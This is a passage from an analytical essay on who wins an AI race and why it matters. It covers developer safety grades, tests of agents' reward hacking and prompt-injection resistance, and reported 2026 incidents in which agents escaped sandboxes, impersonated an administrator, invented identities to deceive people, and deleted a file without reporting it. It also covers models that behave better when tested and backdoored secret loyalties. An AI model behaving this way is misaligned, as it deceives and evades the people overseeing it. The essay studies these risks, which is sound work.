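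Security against theft affects who ends up running the model. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 50% chance of having it stolen. A thief, who skips the developer's precautions, has a 40% chance of losing control. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 28%, nearly three times the risk from the developer alone.

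How much a developer's tests reduce the danger depends on its willingness to stop when they find a problem. If the tests detect 80% of dangerous models but the developer goes ahead after half of the warnings, they prevent only 40% of the possible disasters. Outside testers can find some of the dangers the developer missed, but they add less if they use the same methods. A model that recognises a test might also mislead both.

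A developer that releases a model's weights can't later withdraw the model or prevent other people from removing its safeguards. Suppose 100 groups run a powerful open-weight model, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is 63%. Open weights also let independent researchers look for flaws, but that is a better reason to release a model too weak to cause a catastrophe than one that could cause one.

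The number of developers also limits what a careful winner can achieve. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects may never have had a chance of succeeding, but a careful first builder would still have to worry about later ones. Rendall and colleagues recommend that rivals collaborate on safety research, so that whoever deploys superintelligence first is more likely to know how to align it. If this worked, it would also matter less who deployed it first.

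### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) broadly compares what developers do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table gives the overall scores and the grades for the three areas most relevant to loss of control.

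| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
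| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The last column covers how well companies have prepared for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a D+. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for this. They graded those three above the others mainly for doing their own research and supporting outside researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say this supports their view, since even the most careful companies have no credible plan for keeping control.

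The index is also a poor basis for preferring one country's developers as a group. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about 1. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about 2, and xAI scored lower than two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba. Someone who wanted the more careful side to win would need to know which American company would win. The order can also change quickly. The Independent reported that the Chinese companies had the lowest grades in the December 2025 edition. Half a year later, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh.

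#### Chinese developers

A safety framework is a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not. Some of these companies got a little credit for signing general safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

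The lack of a document does not prove that a company takes no precautions. Chinese developers work under national laws, local rules and technical standards, some binding and some voluntary. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to these so that they would not judge the companies by American habits alone. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research and with measures against the risks of using models internally. They also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to be misaligned. But they thought that leaving everything to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. That criticism seems reasonable, because rules written for today's products may not cover a system that can resist correction.

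#### What the grades measure

The overall score doesn't measure how likely a company is to lose control of its AI. Preparation for extreme risks counts for only a sixth of it, and other parts cover topics like privacy and watermarks. Companies also get credit for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with calls for restraint, for example by answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The four lowest-ranked companies, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the survey. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one.

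Secrecy is widespread among AI companies. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on a separate index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, that scores only what companies disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. DeepSeek and Meta were among the low scorers even though they had published model weights.

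### Testing the models

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to reveal. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, where an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five attempts at every variant. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

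OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Anthropic models cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. These large differences again don't follow national borders.

Cheating rates also vary within a single company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of attempts, which is fairly good, while its Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%, the worst result reported. Google did best on another of Gray Swan's tests, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers who had 15 tries succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for an open-weight model from the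 American company Nvidia. A developer can evidently be good at protecting its agents from outsiders and still release some that cheat on their own.

Cheating on ordinary tasks is far less serious than escaping human control, but the two may be connected. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misalignment. A developer that trains its models not to cheat might therefore also reduce the risk of losing control of them.

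A less comforting explanation for a low score is that the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour when they do. They cite, among other documents, OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that did best. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a model might still recognise that it is being tested. An agent that rarely cheats when someone is checking would get the same score as one that rarely cheats at all.

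The tester's interests matter too. Gray Swan (2026) says in its announcement that it funds its public tests itself and fully controls what it publishes. It also does private evaluations for AI developers and designed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor results suggest that the tests were not biased in its favour, but other groups should still repeat them.

### The incidents of 2026

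Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acted outside their permitted scope during tests in 2026. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which agents escaped their sandboxes and did things nobody had authorised. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to exchange messages about their tasks, and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI apparently knew about this months before the public did. In another, agents invented human identities to deceive people during a security evaluation.

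The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in testing dangerous models, was running that evaluation. It wasn't racing rivals to launch a product, so commercial haste can't fully explain poor containment. The problem also isn't confined to Western developers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers mention an Alibaba incident in which agents acted without permission, though they thought the company had dealt with it properly.

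A common cause is plausible. Most leading developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task, and breaking a rule is sometimes the easiest way to complete one. This explanation requires only a training method that rewards results and a restriction that gets in the way of them, so it can hold even if Moody is right that calling the agents "rogue" treats software as if it were a person. Rendall and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face, among other incidents, as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward.

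The incidents are much less useful for deciding which developer is the most dangerous. OpenAI's agents caused two of the best-known ones, yet its newest model cheated least in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem after the summer. It may also run more agents in riskier tests than its rivals do, which would lead to more incidents even if its agents behaved just as well. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them will also appear worse than one that does neither. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per thousand runs in similar tests with similar safeguards, which developers do not publish.

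The front runners seem to have the same kind of problem to different degrees. That is weaker than what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. People caught these agents and stopped them, and a method that sometimes fails with today's models might improve before anyone builds a superintelligence. But the low rates are not very reassuring. If an agent broke its rules in 0.8% of ordinary tasks, a million tasks would produce 8,000 violations. Nobody knows whether the rate in ordinary use is close to the rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, but with a superintelligence, one serious violation might be enough for people to lose control.

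### Promises under pressure

All these comparisons describe how developers behave now, but the risk of losing control would depend on how they behaved at the end of a close race, when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

Companies' published policies are a weak guide to how they will behave, because they can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything lasting in its place. Some of the new policies depend on what competitors do, so the differences between builders are partly a product of the race. The four companies once made different promises,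 but they may end up behaving alike if each copies the least careful of them.

The risk depends partly on who inside a company can block its leaders' decisions. According to the institute, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The risk also depends on when testing happens. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Testing before public release may be soon enough for a chatbot that might give dangerous advice, but a system capable of escaping could do so while only employees were using it.

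The institute could not compare how well companies protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It says its approach may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe, and it had to assume that official company reports were true. Outsiders therefore know least about security, culture and honesty, which are among the things most likely to determine what happens in a crisis. The pauses that followed some of the 2026 incidents are better evidence than a policy document, because companies gave something up by pausing, but the pauses were short.

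In a race between countries, the people who wrote a company's safety policy might not be the ones who decide whether to continue development. Rendall and colleagues expect states that want more international influence to be behind the most powerful systems. A government that thought it was about to lose could order a careful company to continue, and the company's safety grades would then be a poor guide to the risk.

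## If AI stays under human control, how much does it matter who wins?

If the winner can make its AI do exactly what it is told, the danger depends on who gives the orders and what they want. An AI that obeys every lawful order will also obey unlawful ones unless somebody has designed it to tell the difference.

### The case for fearing an authoritarian winner

Rulers need people to arrest dissidents, read intercepted messages and fire on crowds, and a ruler whose police and soldiers refuse will soon fall. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that this need for people limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. AI could do the same work without ever refusing.

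In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator could use superintelligence to stay in power. Millions of robots would police the population, loyal AI systems would assess every citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detection would expose anyone disloyal. The dictator would control all of it and no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. No dictatorship has been permanent so far, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove almost everything that has brought dictators down in the past.

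Some of this would not require robots. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. An AI assistant that had collected information about someone for years could also shape that person's opinions. A dictator could find these tools useful even if they were inaccurate. In a country of a billion people, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of loyal citizens would accuse about ten million innocent people, an error rate that a dictator might accept but no fair court could.

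Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), because China combines strong AI capabilities, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. The party has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and it exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. In a policy paper about the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic similarly calls the CCP the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

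Other countries might suffer too. Bauschard quotes Amodei's September essay as claiming that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Amodei argues that even if Chinese developers kept control of their systems, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a stronger claim from the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

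#### Why a democracy might be a safer winner

Aschenbrenner's best argument for democracy is that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a system that can find and correct its mistakes. That ability matters much more if the winner can make its choices permanent. Voters can remove a government that turns out to be wrong, and courts and newspapers can expose what it has done, but nobody is left to correct a dictator who has eliminated all opposition.

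A democratic winner might also share more of its power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would trade chips freely, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them eventually would.

Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear bargain in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses of the technology if they accepted rules against the spread of weapons. History gives this hope some support, since the United States was the only nuclear power for four years after the Second World War and did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. But the countries that accepted the later bargain got help with reactors but no say in how the United States used its bombs.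 Amodei's coalition would similarly deny chips to adversaries and make staying outside increasingly unattractive, so a government that did not want to join might have trouble telling the offer from a threat.

### What the argument leaves out

Bauschard mostly agrees that the United States should keep up with China, but thinks Amodei asserts the grave danger more than he demonstrates it. A Chinese lead on a general ranking of models would not by itself endanger anyone. Bauschard's example of a real danger is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. China would also have to be able to use that advantage at scale before the next American model removed it.

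Even if China became able to dominate other countries, it would still have to want to. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions, but he cites its mass detention of Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong, its threats against Taiwan and its aim of a world order centred on China. Most of these examples concern people whom Beijing regards as its own subjects. They are good evidence of what the party would do to those people with better tools, but weaker evidence of what it would do to Brazil or France. Those countries would still have reason to worry, because China would have less reason to hold back if nobody could resist it.

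The argument also tends to include harm that would happen whoever won. China could finish second and still have AI good enough to police its own population. Amodei himself says that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China. He adds that the world could split into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each repressing its own people and unable to overpower the others.

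An American victory would therefore spare the Chinese people suffering only if the United States used its lead to change how China is governed. Amodei wants a dominant coalition of democracies to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. This aim is much more ambitious than self-defence, and anyone who counts the suffering of Chinese citizens as a reason for America to win has to defend that larger aim.

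#### Who benefits from the warnings

Many of the people who warn about China also profit from the warnings. Transformer points out that Andreessen made his remark in an essay against AI safety regulation. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. The leaders of two technology companies, Palantir and Scale AI, urged the US military to spend more on AI to counter China. Their companies have won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after he published his essays. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

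Transformer accepts that some of the advocates are sincere, and people with money at stake can still be right. But their interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence about what China wants. Transformer says the idea of a race may rest on basic misconceptions about China's goals. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, wants people to ask whose agendas the talk of rivalry serves.

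### How a few people could seize power

Naming "the United States" or "China" as the winner doesn't specify who would control the AI. It might be an elected government answering to a parliament, a president acting alone, the head of a company or a handful of engineers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use AI to take over a country. The most basic concern is that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and staff whose refusal to cooperate has always limited rulers. Suppose each person in a plot has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 200 people will stay secret only about 2% of the time. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, it will stay secret about 90% of the time. Real people don't decide independently, since soldiers often wait to see which side is winning, but needing fewer people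 still helps a plotter.

An elected president could legally start automating parts of the army and civil service to save money, and require the new systems to follow the president's instructions. Nobody would need to be planning a coup at that stage, but the opportunity for one would exist once the machines outnumbered the people who could refuse orders.

AI systems may also be secretly loyal to a few people. Somebody with access to a model's training could train it to serve one person and behave normally the rest of the time. If the army and the ministries then adopted the model, that person could take control of them without persuading any generals. A model that helped to train its successors might pass the loyalty on to them. Testing might not reveal the loyalty if the model could detect that it was being tested.

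Finally, a few people may have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A company's leaders could use a new model for months before anyone outside had something comparable. It might help them find weaknesses in government networks, or plan a takeover far better than the authorities could plan to prevent one.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would let the United States defeat any other military. If so, the few Americans in charge of it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and a coup would be much more likely to succeed.

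Katzke and Futerman conclude a little too quickly that an AI powerful enough to defeat foreign rivals could also be used to seize power at home. The American government can send police to a data centre in Virginia, or cut off its electricity, far more easily than it can do either in China. An AI might therefore give its owner a decisive advantage abroad but not at home. This is reassuring only if the people plotting to seize power are outside the government and somebody discovers the plot in time.

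In another respect, seizing power at home is easier than winning a race. The main obstacle to dominating a rival is its nuclear weapons, which are no use against a coup. A small group might therefore take over its own country with AI far too weak to conquer another one.

### Could this happen in a democracy?

Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors he worries about, after the CCP. Democracies normally have safeguards against using soldiers and spies on their own citizens, but many of these safeguards depend on such an operation needing a lot of people. Amodei adds that some democracies have already let their safeguards weaken.

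The law may also fail to prevent surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the constitution. It had little reason to try when nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. American agencies can also buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, which Amodei wants Congress to stop.

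His general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as completely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, because Ukraine has needed drones to defend itself, but a small group could use a drone army to seize power.

The rule is sensible but hard to apply when the customer is a government. The Decoder reports that critics of Amodei's essay pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnerships with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency track migrants. A company can prohibit certain uses, but it may find it much harder to know how its model is used inside a classified system, and a government that dislikes its terms can go to a competitor.

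A coup is possible in China too. A Chinese leader with a fully obedient army and police force would no longer need the party, and an engineer with a model secretly loyal to them might be able to overthrow the leader. Party officials therefore have selfish reasons to want some limits on who commands the AI, even if they have no interest in democracy.

#### One national project or several companies

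Some Americans want a new Manhattan Project to build the country's most powerful AI. A single project could end the race between American companies and might be easier to protect from spies. It would also put that AI under one chain of command.

Several companies with comparable AI can check one another. If insiders at one company attempted a takeover, the government could use the other companies' systems to detect and defend against it. But more companies also means more people who could try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each company has a 5% chance of producing a takeover attempt, and that an attempt succeeds half the time if there is only one company. The overall risk is then 2.5%. With four companies, the chance of at least one attempt rises to nearly 19%, but if rival AI cuts each attempt's chance of success to 10%, the overall risk falls to about 2%.

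In this example, four companies are safer than one project only if each attempt is about a quarter as likely to succeed. That seems achievable if the companies are close in capability and independent of one another, but not if one is far ahead, because the others' AI would then be a poor defence. Having four companies also wouldn't help much against a president who could order all of them to cooperate.

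A national project also makes a coup by the president more dangerous. A company that wanted to overthrow the government would have to defeat the army, whereas a president who controlled the project would already command the army. Katzke and Futerman add that a project in a hurry would have to work secretly and without public input. Congress could insist on inspecting it, but most legislators wouldn't be allowed to see the technology, so they couldn't easily judge it.

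A single project is therefore likely to reduce the danger from competition between American companies and increase the danger of a takeover from inside. The size of the increase depends on whether people outside the president's control could inspect the project and stop it.

### Safeguards and their weak points

The most direct safeguard is to build AI that refuses to help with a coup. Katzke and Futerman compare such an AI to a soldier who refuses illegal orders, and say a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions. Amodei suggests that designers could similarly train autonomous weapons to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, and that a panel of lawyers or judges could control an off switch.

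An AI that can refuse its operators is, to that extent, outside their control. If its judgement is poor, it might reject a lawful order in an emergency. After a disputed election, it might have to decide which candidate to obey as the lawful president. A narrow rule, such as never attacking the legislature, would avoid most of these problems but would be easier to get around. Anyone who can retrain the model may also be able to remove the rule.

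Amodei would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police. A drone built to fight abroad could still fly at home, and a ban would not deter somebody willing to overthrow the constitution. The law could still help earlier on, by stopping police forces from buying such weapons and making clear to officers and engineers which orders they ought to refuse. It would be much less useful once somebody could seize power without other people's cooperation.

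Spreading access to AI would make it harder for a few people to have capabilities that everyone else lacks. Amodei suggests that anyone facing government legal or regulatory action should be entitled to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them, just as a defendant is entitled to a lawyer. This would protect people from an overbearing agency, but not from a coup, which doesn't go through legal proceedings. It could also conflict with other safety measures, since the most capable models may be too dangerous to give to everyone. And if the government keeps its best model secret, citizens can't tell whether theirs is as good.

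Guarding against secret loyalties requires records of how developers trained each model, and independent auditors who can examine the training data as well as the finished system. Several people should have to approve any change, so that nobody can tamper with a model alone. These precautions resemble security against foreign spies, but here the culprit may be the person in charge of security. Auditors chosen by a company's chief executive would also be badly placed to detect tampering that the executive had ordered.

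AI might also help a winner make promises that others can trust. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. For instance, a dominant country might instruct its military AI not to attack its neighbours, and let them check that nobody had changed the instructions. It would then matter less who won, but only if the neighbours could be sure they were inspecting the system that controlled the weapons.

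Katzke and Futerman are not certain that anyone could place effective limits on the people who control a superintelligence. If nobody can, they write, the best case may be "enlightened despotism". In that case, a democracy could win the race but not remain a democracy.

### If a company wins

A company could become powerful without a coup. Amodei mentions the East India Company, which acquired some characteristics of a state, and the Gilded Age in the United States. His January essay lists AI companies last among his worries, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. They control large data centres, know better than anyone how to use their models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what a company would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal, or at least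 very suspicious.

Charters express a company's aims but do little to enforce them. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power", but the company itself decides what counts as undue. Amodei suggests more specific public commitments, such as not stockpiling military hardware and not letting one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Outsiders who learned of such conduct could at least tell that it broke the commitment.

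Ownership affects who can dismiss the people in charge. A founder with most of the votes can replace directors who object to a plan, while a chief executive who owns little stock is easier to remove. But ordinary shareholders are a weak check, because they may welcome a monopoly that makes them rich. Amodei argues that normal corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses like fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies.

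Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Amodei calls it one example of the separation of power that AI companies need and says the industry should go further. Such a body may be able to restrain a chief executive who openly abandons the company's mission. It would have more trouble with one who secretly used an unreleased model, because it can only act on what it knows.

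State oversight is stronger, since governments can inspect, fine and arrest. Amodei's proposal would require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It would need at least one more category to cover secret loyalties or a plan by a company's own leaders to seize power.

Oversight also gives the state more power over AI. An official who can block a company's model might use that power to demand favours, so Amodei would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. He concludes that AI can't safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". The two can check each other as long as they remain separate, but a president and a company that colluded could evade most of these safeguards.

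Who wins a race between two American companies matters less if both face the same courts and inspectors, and neither is strong enough to ignore them. It matters more if the winner gets far ahead before the government understands what the company has built. The company's voting rules and internal checks might then determine who governs the country.

### When the difference is large, small or reversed

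Suppose the winner, whether an autocracy or a democracy, has a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Let r be the chance that an autocratic winner would use its lead to impose lasting rule on other countries, and q the chance that a few people would seize power in a winning democracy and do the same. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a democratic victory lowers the risk by r − q. The values in the table are invented.

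| Autocratic winner | Democratic winner | r | q | Advantage of a democratic win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to rule others | Strong checks | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Wants to rule others | Weak checks | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Mainly wants to rule at home | Strong checks | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Mainly wants to rule at home | Weak checks | 15% | 40% | −25 points |

Aschenbrenner and Andreessen are describing something like the top row. The difference is that large only if the autocracy wants to control other countries and the democracy keeps its checks on power while developing the most powerful weapon in history. If nobody could dominate, the difference would be much smaller for the rest of the world, though a coup in the United States would still be a disaster for Americans.

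The difference reverses in the bottom row, where a democracy loses its own freedom and its new rulers are more aggressive than the rival it feared. This could happen even if Americans are no worse people than the Chinese, for example if the United States won by concentrating its AI in a secret project that nobody could inspect, while China's leaders cared mostly about staying in power at home.

Haste and secrecy are likely to raise q, so how a democracy races affects how much its victory is worth. Americans can lower q by strengthening the checks on their own government and companies. They have much less influence over r, which depends on the intentions of China's leaders. Those intentions may change once the leaders have the power to act on them.

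## What dangers remain if nobody wins?

Developers have only short leads over one another, so a multipolar outcome, with several comparable powers and no winner, is plausible. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative blog essay, distinguishes an oligopoly of a handful of competing AI systems from a population so large that it behaves more like a market or an ecosystem. A handful of powers could at least try to negotiate with one another, while a very large number could not.

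### A race without a finish line

If nobody can win, no company gets far enough ahead to slow down, and every advance starts another contest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same danger can return at later stages. The first AGI might be safe but a more powerful successor misaligned, or a safeguard against misuse might work for years and then fail when different people take charge. A company that was careful at one level of capability would have to be careful again at the next, with its rivals still close.

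The pressure might be weaker, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that countries don't race for GDP, because it has no finish line, and that losing is much less frightening if the loser can catch up later. A developer a few months behind might lose only some market share.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity between teams makes each race safer. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, one race has a 60% chance of disaster. Lowering enmity to 0.25 reduces that to 20%. But if the teams race four times at this lower enmity, each time at a higher level of capability, the chance of at least one disaster is 59%, almost the same as for one race at 0.5. The leader takes full precautions every time only if enmity is 0.2 or less, and then the number of races no longer matters.

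An endless race is much safer if the competitors believe it is endless. A government that wrongly expected each new model to give its rival a decisive advantage would have high enmity every time.

### More groups that could cause a catastrophe

A dominant winner could stop other people from building dangerous AI. Without one, the number of groups that can build it may keep growing. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make restrictions on chips less useful.

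The risk of catastrophe can grow with the number of groups that have dangerous AI. Suppose each group has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18% with one group (1 − 0.99^20) and about 63% with five (1 − 0.99^100). The 1% is invented, and the table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | One group | Five groups |
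|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% risk each year | 18% | 63% |
| Other groups stop four-fifths of catastrophes | 18% | 18% |
| All groups fail together or not at all | 18% | 18% |
| Each group's risk falls by a fifth every year | 5% | 22% |

Shared defences could include warnings about new attacks, fixes for software flaws and stocks of vaccines. In this example, they have to stop four out of five catastrophes just to make five groups as safe as one.

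The figure also falls to 18% if the groups fail together. Catastrophes are then rarer because the groups share the same weaknesses, but when one comes, nobody is in a position to help. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a version of this problem in which many AI agents run on the same model. One unusual input can make all of them fail at once, and because they agree, a person monitoring them may think they have checked one another's work. Five companies that use similar training methods may provide much less protection than five independent ones. The agents that broke their rules in 2026 came from several developers but probably broke them for similar reasons.

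Learning helps in both columns as long as what people learn still applies. If each new level of capability returned the yearly risk to 1%, the improvement in the last row would disappear. Companies that hid their accidents would also learn more slowly than assumed in the table.

Real groups would not be equally careful. Suppose four of the five each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and the fifth has a 3% chance. The chance of a catastrophe over twenty years is then about 50%. Making the four careful groups perfectly safe would lower it only to 46%, while making the fifth as careful as the others would lower it to below 10%. In that case, safety research at the most careful groups would do much less good than getting the least careful one to adopt the safety methods the others already know.

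### Handing over decisions

People could also lose control gradually, without a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if every AI system does what its users ask. In its account, economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI did all this better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people. People would also have less influence over them through voting and spending.

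Competition makes it hard to refuse to hand decisions to AI. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One has people review every important decision and grows 2% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows 7%. After twenty years the first firm has 28% of their combined business, and after forty years it has 13%, though nobody at either firm chose to put AI in charge of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on countries, since a country that relied on people for defence or economic planning might lose ground to one that gave AI more power.

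The growth rates are invented, and the argument assumes that delegating to AI is an advantage even after counting its failures. A bank whose unsupervised AI lost its customers' savings would not outgrow its rivals. A government could also require all its companies to keep people in charge, so that none of them lost business to a domestic rival that delegated more. But in a multipolar world it could not impose the rule on foreign companies, and it might drop the rule if its own companies began losing business to them.

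Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could make up for the failure of another. If AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Governments that live on oil revenue already need their citizens' cooperation less. This is only a tendency, since Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, though it was a democracy before it found any oil.

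In the milder version of this future, people stay wealthy and may get richer, but gradually lose influence over what happens. In the worse version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Even knowing when to act would be hard. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise finds that a gradual loss of control has no single defining event, and concludes that much of the prevention must happen as AI enters society. Governments would need to manage how organisations adopt AI and make sure that people can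 still meet their needs. A law that blocked models above some capability level might never apply, because the harm could come from millions of reasonable uses of permitted models.

### Shocks that add up

A gradual process could also end violently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

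Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where fake evidence and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked machines attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Such problems can make one another worse. After a blackout, for example, a government would struggle to organise repairs if nobody believed its announcements.

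The damage accumulates if shocks come faster than society can recover from them. Suppose each shock removes 10 points of resilience out of 100 and repairs restore 5 points a year. Society would recover fully from a shock every two years, but a shock every year would halve its resilience in ten years. Racing can therefore make a collapse more likely by bringing shocks closer together, even if no single shock gets worse. Having many developers makes prevention harder, because each can say, as polluters do, that its own contribution is small.

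*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's account, because blackouts, unemployment and political breakdown would make it harder to build chips and data centres, which might slow down the technology causing the disruption. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could continue through decades of prosperity.

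### The case for several powers

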